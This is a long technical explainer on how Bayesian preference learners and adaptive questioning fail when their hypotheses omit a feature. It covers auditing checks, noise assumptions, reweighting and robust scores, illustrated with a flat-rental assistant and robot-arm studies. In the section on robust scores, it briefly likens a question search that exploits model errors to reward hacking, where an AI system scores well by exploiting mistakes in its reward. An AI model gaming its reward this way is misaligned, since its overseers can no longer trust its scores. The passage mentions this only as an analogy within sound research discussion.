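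The simulations also leave out fatigue. A simulated user answers the 413th question as carefully as the first, but a real user would have spent almost 14 hours trying out robot settings by then. Adaptive questions may also be more tiring if they often involve close choices. Boerstler and colleagues found that people's answers were less stable on comparisons they found difficult, so a method that favours such comparisons may get less reliable answers than its designer expects.

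Park and Collins haven't yet tested their method on people. The two kidney studies did involve people, but neither used adaptive questions. Keswani and colleagues call for experiments in which participants answer both adaptive and random questions, and expect such experiments to be expensive and slow.

Such an experiment would still lack the known preferences that simulations have, so researchers could only check the learner's predictions against further answers, which are also unreliable. On the controversial kidney comparisons, even a learner that always predicted a person's usual choice would have been wrong 10–18% of the time, so the 10% error that Park and Collins use as their target may be unachievable for difficult questions.

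## How to tell that the hypotheses are missing something

A learner can become confident even if none of its hypotheses fits, because the posterior only measures how probable each one is relative to the others.

*Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy* (Zurek, Bobu and colleagues, 2021) describes a test with a simulated robot arm that helps a person steer it. The arm's model included two possible goals, and the researchers gave it a path that led straight to a third. The probability of one of the two modeled goals quickly rose to 1, because the path fitted that goal better than the other. A robot that took control in proportion to this probability would have overridden the user completely.

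### Comparing forecasts with answers

An auditor can start with the interview record. The learner forecasts the answer to each question before asking it, so the auditor can look up the probability it gave to the actual answer and measure the error in bits, as Sloman and colleagues did in their simulations.

Suppose the tenant who cares only about gardens has answered Learner A's question 1 ten times and picked each flat five times. The learner's total error is 17.4 bits, compared with an average of 5.7 bits for a tenant who fits one of its hypotheses. Forecasting fifty-fifty every time would have given a total error of 10 bits. The learner does worse than that in 89% of ten-question interviews with the garden tenant, but also in 7% of interviews with a tenant who cares only about price or only about the commute.

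The five-five split itself has a probability of 0.0015 under either of the learner's hypotheses and 0.246 if the tenant is flipping a coin. The learner can't make this comparison, because coin flipping isn't among its hypotheses. The designer can add it as a reserve hypothesis, "something else, answers look random", which predicts 50% for every question. If its prior is 1% and the other two share the rest, its probability after the five-five split is

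$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.2461}{0.01 \times 0.2461 + 0.99 \times 0.0015} \approx 0.63$$

Other splits are less clear.

| Split of ten answers | How often the garden tenant gives it | How often a price or commute tenant gives it | Reserve hypothesis afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–5 | 25% | 0.15% | 63% |
| 6–4 | 41% | 1.1% | 27% |
| 7–3 | 23% | 5.7% | 4% |
| 8–2 or more uneven | 11% | 93% | below 0.5% |

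The reserve hypothesis is therefore ahead in only a quarter of interviews with the garden tenant after ten answers, but in about 96% after 30.

The reserve hypothesis doesn't help the learner find out what is missing, though. Like the other two hypotheses, it gives each answer to the garden question a 50% chance, so that question still scores zero and the learner keeps asking question 1.

A missing feature also doesn't always make answers look random. In the earlier example of the tenant with a hidden taste for gardens, the expensive, nearby flat had a garden every time, so "commute only" predicted the answers perfectly. Comparing forecasts with those answers would not reveal that the hypotheses left out gardens.

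### Repeated questions and a random test set

The auditor can next ask some questions twice to find out how predictable the person is. If someone picks a given flat with probability $p$, their two answers agree with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$. When 82% of repeated answers agree, no model can be expected to predict more than 90% of the answers. When only half agree, no model can be expected to do better than chance on those questions.

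When repeating a question, it helps to ask several others in between and to swap the order of the flats. Someone who recognises the pair may repeat their earlier answer, and someone who takes the first flat without reading will choose the other flat when the order changes.

The third check is to test the learner on random questions. The auditor draws them from the flats the tenant will have to choose between, and the learner predicts the answers without updating on them. The questions need to be random because the ones the learner chooses usually aren't representative of the choices the tenant will face.

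For the tenant with the hidden taste for gardens, the learner now assigns nearly all its probability to "commute only" and predicts that they will pick the cheap flat 10% of the time. If a quarter of the expensive, nearby flats have gardens, the tenant will pick the cheap one 70% of the time. Over ten test questions, the learner predicts one cheap choice, but the tenant will make about seven. The tenant gives the same answer to 82% of repeated questions, so a good model could predict about 90% of their answers. The learner gets only about 30% right, so noise can't explain most of the errors.

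Ten repeats and ten test questions would triple the length of a ten-question interview. An auditor with access to many tenants can instead ask each tenant just two extra questions and average the results. But that average may look good even if the learner is badly wrong about a minority of tenants, so the auditor should also look at how the errors are distributed.

### Changing the assumptions and asking the person

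The auditor can then run the system again with a different prior or feature set. They can use simulated tenants to check whether the questions change, and reuse the stored answers to check whether the conclusions change, without asking real tenants anything more.

From the same ten answers, split five-five, Learner A concludes that price and the commute are equally likely. Learner B, whose hypotheses are "price only" and "garden only", would be 99.4% sure that the tenant cares only about gardens. The conclusion therefore depends on which hypotheses the designer listed. Learner B is right about this tenant, but "parking only" would have fitted the answers just as well. Agreement between the two learners wouldn't have proved much either, since both lists could be missing the same feature.

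Finally, the auditor can ask the tenant in free text what mattered to them. This is the only one of the five checks in which the tenant can directly name something nobody had thought of. Asking after the comparisons keeps the tenant's explanation from influencing their choices. People can't always explain their choices accurately, so the auditor should test the explanation with further comparisons. If the tenant mentions gardens and then picks the garden in at least nine out of ten versions of question 3, the result is convincing, because someone answering at random would do so only about 1% of the time.

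### Estimating whether any hypothesis fits

The idea of having a preference learner check its own hypothesis space in this way comes from robotics. In *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) pointed out that existing methods used human input to infer which hypothesis was correct, but did not check whether any of them was. In their example, a person pushes a robot arm away from their body. The robot has no feature for its distance from people, but the push also brings the arm closer to the table, so the robot wrongly learns to stay near the table.

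Their method estimates the reliability $\beta$ from each push instead of fixing it in advance. It compares the force the person used, $u$, with the smallest force $u^*$ that would have changed the known features by the same amount:

$$\hat\beta = \frac{k}{2\left(\lVert u\rVert^2 - \lVert u^*\rVert^2\right)}$$

Here $k$ is the number of dimensions of the force, seven for an arm with seven joints. Someone who wants the arm lower will push it straight down and waste little force. If the squared force is 10 and 9 would have been enough, the estimate is 3.5. If 3 would have been enough, most of the force went into something the robot has no feature for, and the estimate is 0.5.

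The robot uses this estimate to calculate the probability that the push was about a known feature. The lower this probability, the less the robot changes its weights, and at zero it ignores the push. The alternative explanation, that the change in the known features was noise, plays the same role as the reserve hypothesis in the flat example.

To find out which values of $\hat\beta$ to expect, the researchers asked 12 people to correct a real robot arm carrying a cup. Each person tried to change one thing, such as the cup's height above the table. The researchers then removed features from the robot's list and recalculated $\hat\beta$. It was significantly higher when the list included the feature the person was correcting (p = 0.0017).

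A user study, also with 12 people, compared this robot with one that treated every push as reliable. When the relevant feature was missing, the robot that estimated $\beta$ moved more like the researchers' target (p = 0.001). When the feature was present, the two robots didn't differ significantly. Participants also noticed less unintended learning in the robot that estimated $\beta$, but they didn't rate it significantly better at doing the task as they wanted. This is to be expected, because ignoring a push keeps the robot from learning the wrong thing but doesn't teach it what the person wants.

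Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, extended the method to demonstrations. The robot now calculates a joint posterior over the weights $w$ and $\beta$. It raises a flag if the most probable $\beta$ is below a threshold $\epsilon$ for every possible set of weights:

$$\arg\max_\beta P(\beta \mid w, \text{demonstrations}) < \epsilon \quad \text{for all } w$$

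The weights must have a fixed overall size, because doubling them and halving $\beta$ would give the same predictions.

Twelve people guided a robot arm carrying a cup from a shelf to a table. The robot's features were the efficiency of the movement, the distance to the table and the distance to a laptop.

| What people tried to show | Feature on the robot's list? | What the robot inferred |
|---|---|---|
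| Stay away from the laptop | Yes | Right weights and high $\beta$ for 10 of 12 demonstrations |
| Stay away from the person | No | Low $\beta$ for all weights |
| Stay away from the person, with a different starting position | No | High $\beta$ for "avoid the laptop" after some demonstrations |
| Keep the cup close to the table | Yes | No clear result from a single demonstration, right weights from all 12 |

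In the third case, the method missed the problem because some paths that avoided the person also avoided the laptop, just as the garden always came with the nearby flat. In the fourth, it nearly raised a false alarm because most people lowered the cup gradually, while the robot's formula rates lowering it immediately as best. Combining all 12 demonstrations reduced both errors. Bobu and colleagues warn that misses are more likely with richer hypothesis spaces, because almost any single input will fit some hypothesis, and that only plentiful, varied data can help.

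The same approach works for the flat assistant. Suppose Learner A considers reliabilities of 50%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% equally likely instead of assuming 90%. If the tenant picks the cheap flat seven times out of ten, the odds in favour of "price only" are about 5 to 1, compared with 6,561 to 1 under the fixed assumption. If the tenant instead picks it five times out of ten, the probability that reliability is 90% falls from 20% to 0.3%.

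Later work uses the estimate to decide what the robot should do next. The robot arm built by Zurek and colleagues helps steer only when a known goal explains the person's movements well. In their case study, it left the user in full control when the user was moving toward a goal or doing a pouring task that it didn't know. It then asked for demonstrations so it could add the new task to its list.

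### A noisy person or a missing feature

A low reliability estimate can mean that the person is careless or that the learner lacks a feature. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish a missing hypothesis from a wrong model of how people act. In the flat example, a distracted tenant who cares only about price but picks the cheap flat just 60% of the time would split ten answers five-five in 20% of interviews. The garden tenant would do so in 25%, so a five-five split is only weak evidence that a feature is missing.

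Repeated questions and the garden question together let us tell these tenants apart. The tenant in the last row of the table has the hidden taste for gardens, and half of the expensive, nearby flats in question 1 have a garden.

| Tenant | Picks the cheap flat in question 1 | Gives the same answer to a repeated question 1 | Picks the garden in question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cares only about price, distracted | 60% | 52% | 50% |
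| Cares only about gardens | 50% | 50% | 90% |
| Cares about price and, more strongly, gardens | 50% | 82% | 99% |

If the answers look random overall but the tenant answers the same way each time the same two flats come up, the flats must differ in something the learner doesn't record. Inconsistent answers to a repeated pair are harder to interpret, because the tenant may be careless or may not care about price or the commute. Only a question that varies something other than price or the commute can distinguish the two. The learner gives such questions a score of zero, so they have to come from the random test set or from the auditor.

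A related confusion arises with features that are on the list. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) gives each feature its own $\beta$, which represents how much attention the person paid to it while demonstrating. Suppose a tenant shows the assistant five flats they liked, all with rents near €900 but with commutes from 10 to 70 minutes. The assistant can't tell from these flats whether the tenant is indifferent to the commute or didn't look at it, because the likelihood contains only the product of the weight and $\beta$, which is zero in both cases.

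Their robot treats an unusually large variation in a feature as a sign that the person may have neglected it. It then says which feature it is uncertain about and asks for more demonstrations. If the feature still varies widely when the person is paying attention to it, they probably don't care about it.

In a study with 12 people and a real robot arm, this explanation led to more useful demonstrations than either giving no guidance or showing the robot's current behaviour (p < 0.001 for both). The effect was small. On a scale from 0 to 1, the learned reward rose by about 0.02 with the explanation and fell by about 0.02 without it. The explanation always named the right feature, but a real diagnosis might name the wrong one.

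The robot can follow up with comparisons instead of demonstrations. According to *Asking Smarter Questions*, people rated the physical demand of comparisons at 3.8 out of 100 and of guiding the arm by hand at 31.7, although the overall workload didn't differ significantly. With either kind of follow-up, the robot can name only features on its list. An assistant built this way could find out that a tenant had overlooked the commute, but not that they wanted a garden if gardens weren't on its list.

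## How to make the result depend less on the assumptions

If a learner fails these checks, its designer can change how much weight the learner gives each answer, which questions it asks, how it scores those questions, which preferences it considers, or what the tenant can say. Only the last two changes can add gardens to learner A's list. The other three limit the damage while gardens are missing.

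### Assuming noisier answers

The easiest remedy is to lower the reliability that the learner assumes for each choice. At the 90% used so far, each choice multiplies the odds by nine, so a lead of two choices in question 1 makes learner A 98.8% sure of "price only" or "commute only". At 60%, each choice multiplies the odds by only 1.5, and the same lead leaves the learner 69% sure.

This helps with the garden tenant, who answers question 1 at random. After 100 answers, the learner is at least 98.8% sure of a false hypothesis in 27% of interviews, down from 92%. The percentage keeps rising in longer interviews, though, so the extra noise only delays the mistake.

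This protection lengthens the interview for tenants who do fit the hypotheses. A true price tenant, for example, has to answer about 5.4 times as many questions before the learner reaches the same confidence. The designer also has to adjust the stopping rule. Question 1's EIG falls from 0.531 to 0.029 bits, so with a penalty of 0.1 bits per question, the learner would stop before asking anything.

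The learner can partly avoid this problem by estimating the reliability from the answers, as in the earlier example with five equally likely values from 50% to 90%. The table shows the odds for "price only" over "commute only".

| Assumed reliability | Cheap flat chosen 7 times out of 10 | Cheap flat chosen 9 times out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 6,561 to 1 | 43 million to 1 |
| 60% | 5 to 1 | 26 to 1 |
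| Estimated from the answers | 5 to 1 | 72 to 1 |

Sloman and colleagues tested why assuming more noise helps. When they made the assumed noise ten times as large in their curve-fitting simulations, active learning bias disappeared. They considered whether this was because the model's predictions were more spread out, and so overlapped more with the truth, or because the learner chose slightly different questions. To separate the two explanations, they gave the noisier model the questions selected using the original model. The bias shrank by almost the same amount, so nearly all of the benefit comes from how the learner interprets the answers.

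So assuming more noise doesn't correct the learner's conclusion. In linear regression, the learner eventually fits the same line to a given set of questions whatever noise level it assumes. Assuming more noise just stops it from making confident predictions from a wrong line, and Sloman and colleagues' measure penalises confident mistakes most. Likewise, if every version of question 1 includes a garden, a learner that assumes 60% reliability will take longer but still settle on "commute only" for the tenant with the hidden taste for gardens.

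The remedy was also less complete with yes-or-no answers. In that simulation, more assumed noise reduced the bias but never eliminated it.

### Trusting every answer a little less

Generalised Bayesian inference offers a related way to slow the learner down. It replaces the probability of the answer in Bayes' rule with a loss function, which measures how badly a hypothesis predicted the answer, and a learning rate $\omega$, which sets how much each answer counts. In the simplest version, the learner raises the usual probability to the power $\omega$:

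$$P_\omega(h \mid a, Q) \propto P(h)\,P(a \mid Q, h)^{\omega}$$

With $\omega = 1$, this is Bayes' rule. With $\omega = 0.5$, each answer to question 1 multiplies the odds by three instead of nine, so a lead of two choices gives 90% confidence. For this question, assuming 60% reliability changes the odds as much as setting $\omega$ to 0.18.

*Gibbs optimal design of experiments* (Overstall, Holloway-Brown and McGree, 2023) combined this kind of inference with the choice of experiments. *Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference* (Barlas, Sloman and Kaski, 2025) derived a version of EIG in which the same loss function determines both how much an answer changes the learner's beliefs and how much weight that answer gets when the learner compares questions. As $\omega$ approaches zero, answers change the learner's beliefs less and less, so this score also approaches zero.

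One of their four simulated tasks is close to preference elicitation. An agent answers ten questions, each a choice between two baskets of goods, and the learner estimates the agent's preferences. With $\omega = 0.6$, the new method had a low error when the model was right, when some answers were outliers, and when the noise followed a different distribution than assumed. In the other tasks, the best results with outliers came from a loss function that gives less weight to surprising values, but that function can't be used with the basket task's response model.

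The drawbacks resemble those of assuming more noise. In a task about drug concentrations, the method performed worse than standard EIG when the model was right, because it learned too slowly. When the model was wrong, the simple version with $\omega = 0.2$ got worse as it received more data. Barlas and colleagues say that designers lack a good way to choose $\omega$ before they have any data. *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) calls such formulations "ad hoc" and instead treats the choice of experiment as a decision under the worst plausible model.

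The rule also breaks the guarantee that a question can't shift the learner's beliefs on average. Suppose learner A uses $\omega = 0.5$ and asks question 2, which sets price against a garden. Averaged over the learner's original forecast, the probability of "price only" falls from 50% to 49.4%. The shift is small, but a learner that assumes noisier answers and applies Bayes' rule in full avoids it.

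Barlas and colleagues tested cases with outliers and wrong assumptions about noise. A missing feature is different, because lowering $\omega$ doesn't change what any hypothesis predicts. "Price only" and "commute only" would still predict the same answer to the garden question.

### Random questions and reweighted answers

The designer can make the mix of questions more representative by having the learner draw some of them at random from the choices the tenant will face. Sloman and colleagues recommend such exploratory questions for anyone who can't be sure of the model.

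It may take many random questions to change the result. In the hidden garden example, the learner asks only the version of question 1 with a garden, while random questions would include a garden 25% of the time. If half the questions are random, 62.5% of them all still include a garden, so the learner still settles on "commute only". More than two thirds of the questions would have to be random to reverse that conclusion.

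Reweighting the answers achieves the same with fewer random questions. The learner multiplies each answer's contribution to the log odds by

$$\text{weight} = \frac{\text{how often the question comes up in the target distribution}}{\text{how often the learner asks it}}$$

If half the questions are random, answers about flats with a garden get a weight of 0.25/0.625 = 0.4 and the others get 0.75/0.375 = 2. The weighted mix then matches the market, and the learner chooses "price only", the better of its two hypotheses for this tenant. The learner only needs to record which flats it showed and how likely it was to show them, not whether gardens matter.

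The weights can't help if the learner never asks one of the versions, because there are no answers to that version to weight. They also make the estimate less stable, because a few answers have a large influence on it. With weights of 0.4 and 2 in these proportions, 20 answers carry about as much information as 12.5 equally weighted ones.

In the dispute over market research, Liu and colleagues showed that a Bayesian learner can ignore how it chose its questions. Their argument applies when one of the learner's hypotheses is true, and reweighting then only adds instability. When none is true, reweighting steers the learner toward the hypothesis that best fits the choices the tenant will face. Tang and colleagues cite evidence that reweighting works in other kinds of machine learning. According to Sloman and colleagues, who cite Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), active learning bias doesn't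 always occur in practice, so the correction isn't always worthwhile.

A representative mix of questions still can't add a hypothesis that the learner lacks. Learner A reached a false conclusion about the tenant who cares only about gardens even when the questions were random.

### Scores that allow for a wrong model

Tang and colleagues build representativeness into the score. They start by splitting the learner's average squared error over the target distribution into three parts. Let $f^*$ be the true answer to a question, $\bar f$ the prediction of the best-fitting hypothesis and $\hat f$ the learner's current prediction. Then

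$$\mathbb{E}[(\hat f - f^*)^2] = \mathbb{E}[(\bar f - f^*)^2] + \mathbb{E}[(\hat f - \bar f)^2] + 2\,\mathbb{E}[(\bar f - f^*)(\hat f - \bar f)]$$

The first part is misspecification bias, which no amount of data can remove. The second is estimation bias, the distance between the learner's conclusion and the best conclusion it could have reached. The third part is positive if the two errors tend to point the same way (error amplification) and negative if they tend to cancel out (de-amplification).

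Suppose a tenant would rate a flat 5 and the best-fitting hypothesis predicts 6. If the learner predicts 7, its squared error is 4. This is the sum of the hypothesis's squared error (1), the squared difference between the two predictions (1), and twice the product of the hypothesis's error and that difference (2). If the learner predicts 5.5, the three terms are 1, 0.25 and −1, so its squared error is 0.25 and it does better than the best-fitting hypothesis on this flat.

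In the earlier example of fitting a straight line to $x^2$ from its two ends, the error was 1/30. Even the best line has an error of 1/180, and estimation bias adds the remaining 5/180. The third part is zero in this example. Tang and colleagues note that it is zero in linear regression when the two errors are uncorrelated, which is why earlier analyses left it out.

The learner can't calculate these parts because it doesn't know $f^*$, so they also derive an upper bound on the error. For $n$ answers and $|\mathcal F|$ hypotheses, the following holds with probability at least $1 - \delta$ if the last term, $\hat A$, isn't negative:

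$$\text{error} \le C_\infty\left(B_\infty^2 + \frac{128\,y_\infty^2 \ln(|\mathcal F|/\delta)}{3n} - \sqrt{3}\,\hat A\right)$$

$C_\infty$ is the largest ratio between how often a question comes up in the target distribution and how often the learner asks it. $B_\infty$ is the largest error of the best-fitting hypothesis, and $y_\infty$ is the largest magnitude an answer can have. $\hat A$ is the average of $(\hat f - \bar f)(\bar f - f^*)$ over the questions asked. If $\hat A$ is negative, the bound has the same form with larger constants. In this bound, unrepresentative questions multiply the effect of a wrong model. If the tenant will face even one question that the learner never asks, $C_\infty$ is infinite.

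The bound is too loose to give a useful number for short interviews. If answers lie between −1 and 1, the squared error can't exceed 4. But with two hypotheses, 20 answers and $\delta = 0.05$, the middle term alone is 7.9, and the whole bound is above 4 whatever the other terms are.

The role of $\hat A$ is also doubtful. In the decomposition, a positive product of the two errors increases the error, but it lowers the upper bound. Both can be true, even when the questions are perfectly representative, because lowering the bound doesn't necessarily lower the error. Tang and colleagues say they don't yet know how tight the bound is, so the case for their score has to come mainly from experiments.

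The first of their two scores, R-I (representative and informative), is

$$\text{R-I}(Q) = \text{EIG}(Q)\left(1 - \lambda\,\frac{\text{distance to the target distribution with } Q}{\text{distance to the target distribution without } Q}\right)$$

The distance is the maximum mean discrepancy between the questions asked so far and the target distribution, a standard measure of how much two sets of points differ. The parameter $\lambda$ sets how much the distance counts. With $\lambda = 0.5$, a question worth 0.50 bits that increases the distance by 20% scores 0.20. A question worth 0.35 bits that reduces the distance by 20% scores 0.21, so the learner asks that one instead.

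The second score, R-IDeA, multiplies R-I by a factor for de-amplification. The learner trains a second predictor $g$ to fit the answers so far while disagreeing with its main prediction by at least a margin $\tau$. It then favours questions on which the two disagree strongly:

$$\text{R-IDeA}(Q) = \text{R-I}(Q) \times \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(|\hat f(Q) - g(Q)| - \tau)/\kappa}}$$

Here $\kappa$ controls how abruptly the factor rises, and Tang and colleagues set it to 1. For a tenant with a firm rent limit, such a score could lead an additive learner to ask about rents it hasn't covered yet, where two curves that fit the same answers diverge.

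In simulations, they compared random questions, plain EIG and the two new scores on three tasks: fitting a straight line to a quadratic curve, locating sound sources and estimating how the body processes a drug. R-IDeA had the lowest error in all three main comparisons with a wrong model. In the curve-fitting task, it had a lower error than random questions at both levels of misspecification they tried, while plain EIG did worse than random. In the other two tasks, R-IDeA had the lowest error even though it chose the least representative questions of all the methods, so representativeness can't fully explain its success. When the curve-fitting model was right, all methods ended with similar errors.

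Other settings gave worse results. R-IDeA did worse than random questions in the drug task with $\lambda = 0.25$ and in the sound task with $\lambda = 1$. With $\lambda = 0.25$, both new scores also did worse than random questions when the curve was furthest from a straight line. Tang and colleagues have no method for choosing these settings in advance. When Barlas and colleagues ran R-IDeA on their own version of the drug task, its error with a wrong model was so high that they left it off the graph, although two of the three authors also worked on the R-IDeA paper. None of Tang and colleagues' tasks involved preferences.

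For the flat assistant, both scores have a more basic limit because they multiply EIG by another factor, so learner A's garden question still scores zero. The distance to the target distribution also depends only on features the learner records, so R-I can't show that every question happens to include a garden.

Several proposals address particular errors in the model. *Robust expected information gain for optimal Bayesian experimental design using ambiguity sets* (2022) scores each question by roughly its lowest EIG over all priors close to the designer's. This matters when questions have similar EIGs. If price, commute and garden are equally likely, questions 1 and 2 tie, and moving one percentage point from commute to garden puts question 2 first. But all these priors cover the same hypotheses.

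A learner can also forecast answers with a better model than the one it updates. The review *Optimal experimental design* (2024) calls this approach "at best a partial solution" because the designer has to come up with the better model. In the flat example, even a perfect forecast would leave the garden question with a predicted gain of zero, because neither answer would change learner A's beliefs.

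A more thorough search for the best question can make things worse. In *DIFFBED*, Saravanan, Knowles and colleagues (2026) report that when a response model is inaccurate for some questions, the search picks questions that score well because of the model's errors. They compare this to reward hacking, in which an AI system scores well by exploiting mistakes in its reward. *On the Misinformation in a Statistical Experiment* shows that the experiments a wrong model ranks as most informative can amplify bias and produce confident but incorrect conclusions. A simple precaution is to limit the question pool to flats the tenant could plausibly rent, which would have excluded the €4,000 penthouse.

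### A larger hypothesis space

A designer can make the model less likely to be wrong by letting it represent more possible preferences. One option is a Gaussian process, which did better than a linear model in the assistive robot simulations. Missing features did more harm in those simulations than unnecessary ones, so Park and Collins advise designers to keep features that are moderately likely to matter but not to add every available measurement.

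The learner can also derive new features from the answers. Park and Collins mention earlier work that uses a neural network to add features to a hand-written list. This could work for the flat assistant if its records include photographs or full descriptions, from which the network might learn to recognise gardens, but not if they contain only rent and commute.

Flexible models are harder to interpret, so Sloman and colleagues suggest using one first, inspecting the fitted shape, and then writing a simpler model to match. That takes several rounds of data, so it suits a designer with many tenants to interview better than one conducting a single interview.

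The main objection to a very rich hypothesis space is that it can take away the advantage of choosing questions. The forum post *Statistical learning theory and robust concept learning* explains why. If each question can split the hypotheses in half, the number of questions needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of hypotheses. But suppose the space contains one basic hypothesis and many variants, each differing from it in a different single case. If the basic hypothesis is true, each question can rule out at most one variant.

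With 200 flats, there are 19,900 pairs. Suppose the tenant never makes a mistake, and the hypotheses are "always prefers the cheaper flat" and 19,900 variants that each make an exception for one pair. If each question could halve the set of hypotheses, 15 questions would be enough. But every pair the assistant hasn't yet asked about has the same EIG, about 0.0008 bits at the start, so choosing by EIG is no better than choosing at random. A tenant who always prefers the cheaper flat would have to compare all 19,900 pairs before the assistant could be certain.

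The post suggests that a prior favouring simple hypotheses might help, but doesn't claim that it solves the problem. If the basic hypothesis starts at 99%, the assistant can act on it without checking every exception. But the result then depends mostly on the prior, and the assistant will serve a tenant who is an exception well only if the designer gave exceptions enough weight. Gaussian processes avoid the problem by assuming that a tenant values similar flats similarly, so each answer provides information about many other flats. A tenant with a firm rent limit breaks that assumption. An enlarged space therefore still contains assumptions, although they may be weaker than "price only or commute only".

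### Letting the person go beyond the question

The tenant knows about the garden from the start, but Learner A gives them no way to mention it and couldn't use the information if they did. At least three changes to the learner would let the tenant contribute more.

The simplest change is to let the tenant reject both flats. The response model then needs a probability for "neither" under every hypothesis. Suppose "price only" and "commute only" each give this answer a 5% chance, because one of the two flats should suit such a tenant. The reserve hypothesis, "something else", gives it a 50% chance and starts with a probability of 1%. One rejection raises the reserve hypothesis to 9%, two raise it to 50% and three to 91%. With forced choices, even ten answers split five to five raised it only to 63%. The figures for rejections depend on the designer's guess of 5%, and a tenant who is just picky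 will also raise the reserve hypothesis by rejecting both flats.

Letting the tenant name a new feature is more useful but requires more work. If they write that they want a garden, the assistant first has to find out which flats have one, including those it has already shown. It then adds hypotheses about gardens to the original prior, gives them a probability above zero, and recalculates the posterior from all the stored answers. If it only adjusted its latest posterior, the earlier answers wouldn't count for or against the new hypotheses. It should also include hypotheses that combine gardens with other features, since a tenant who mentions gardens may still care about price.

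The scores then change immediately. Suppose the assistant gives "garden only" 50% and the other two 25% each before it reuses the old answers. Question 2, price against a garden, now scores highest at 0.37 bits, followed by question 1 at 0.27. Question 3 rises from zero to 0.15 bits.

Finally, the tenant can propose a question, perhaps by sending the assistant a listing and asking how it compares. Here the learner can no longer ignore where the question came from, as it can when it chooses the question itself. A tenant chooses in light of their own preferences, so the update needs an extra factor:

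$$P(h \mid Q, a) \propto P(h)\,P(Q \mid h)\,P(a \mid Q, h)$$

If tenants who want gardens send listings with gardens 60% of the time and other tenants do so 10% of the time, a listing with a garden multiplies the odds of "garden only" by six before the tenant has compared anything. The designer needs data to estimate $P(Q \mid h)$, because people may also send whatever they happened to see that morning.

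The evidence for this kind of input is indirect. Open-ended questions did well in studies by Li and colleagues and by Handa and colleagues, but neither study tested whether a Bayesian learner could add a feature partway through an interview.

### A plan for 20 questions

Suppose the assistant may ask one tenant 20 questions and knows nothing about them in advance. It could divide them as follows.

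| Questions | What the assistant asks | What this protects against |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | Random pairs of flats that the tenant could rent, with "neither" as a possible answer | An unrepresentative mix of questions |
| 6 | In free text, what mattered in these choices and what the assistant should also consider | A missing feature |
| 7–14 | Comparisons chosen by EIG, including any new feature, with the reliability estimated from the answers | Wasted effort and unfounded certainty |
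| 15–16 | Two earlier pairs again, in reverse order | Mistaking a careless tenant for one with an unlisted preference |
| 17–20 | New random pairs, which the assistant predicts without learning from them | A confident but wrong conclusion |

Asking the free-text question early may influence the later answers, but a reply after question 20 would come too late for the assistant to use or test. The question is also the most important safeguard against missing a preference about a rare feature. If only ten of the 200 flats have a garden, there is only a 59% chance that at least one of the nine random pairs compares a flat with a garden to one without.

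Tenants who fit the original hypotheses lose little. Even if questions 7 to 14 were all versions of question 1, 81% of tenants who care only about price would pick the cheap flat at least seven times out of eight. Those answers would leave the assistant at least 96% sure of "price only" over "commute only".

Repeating two questions is not enough to judge one tenant's reliability. A tenant who is 90% reliable matches their original answers on both repeats 67% of the time, and one who answers at random does so 25% of the time. The designer should therefore combine the repeats from many tenants.

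The final test catches large errors more reliably than moderate ones. Suppose the assistant's model passes if it correctly predicts at least three of the four choices. A model that is right 90% of the time passes in 95% of interviews. The model that treated the taste for gardens as an interest in the commute was right only 30% of the time, and would pass in 8%. A model that is right 70% of the time still passes in 65% of interviews, so the test misses many moderate errors.

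If the assistant fails, it shouldn't rank flats by its posterior. It can show the tenant an unranked list of every flat within their budget and ask what is wrong with the ones they reject.
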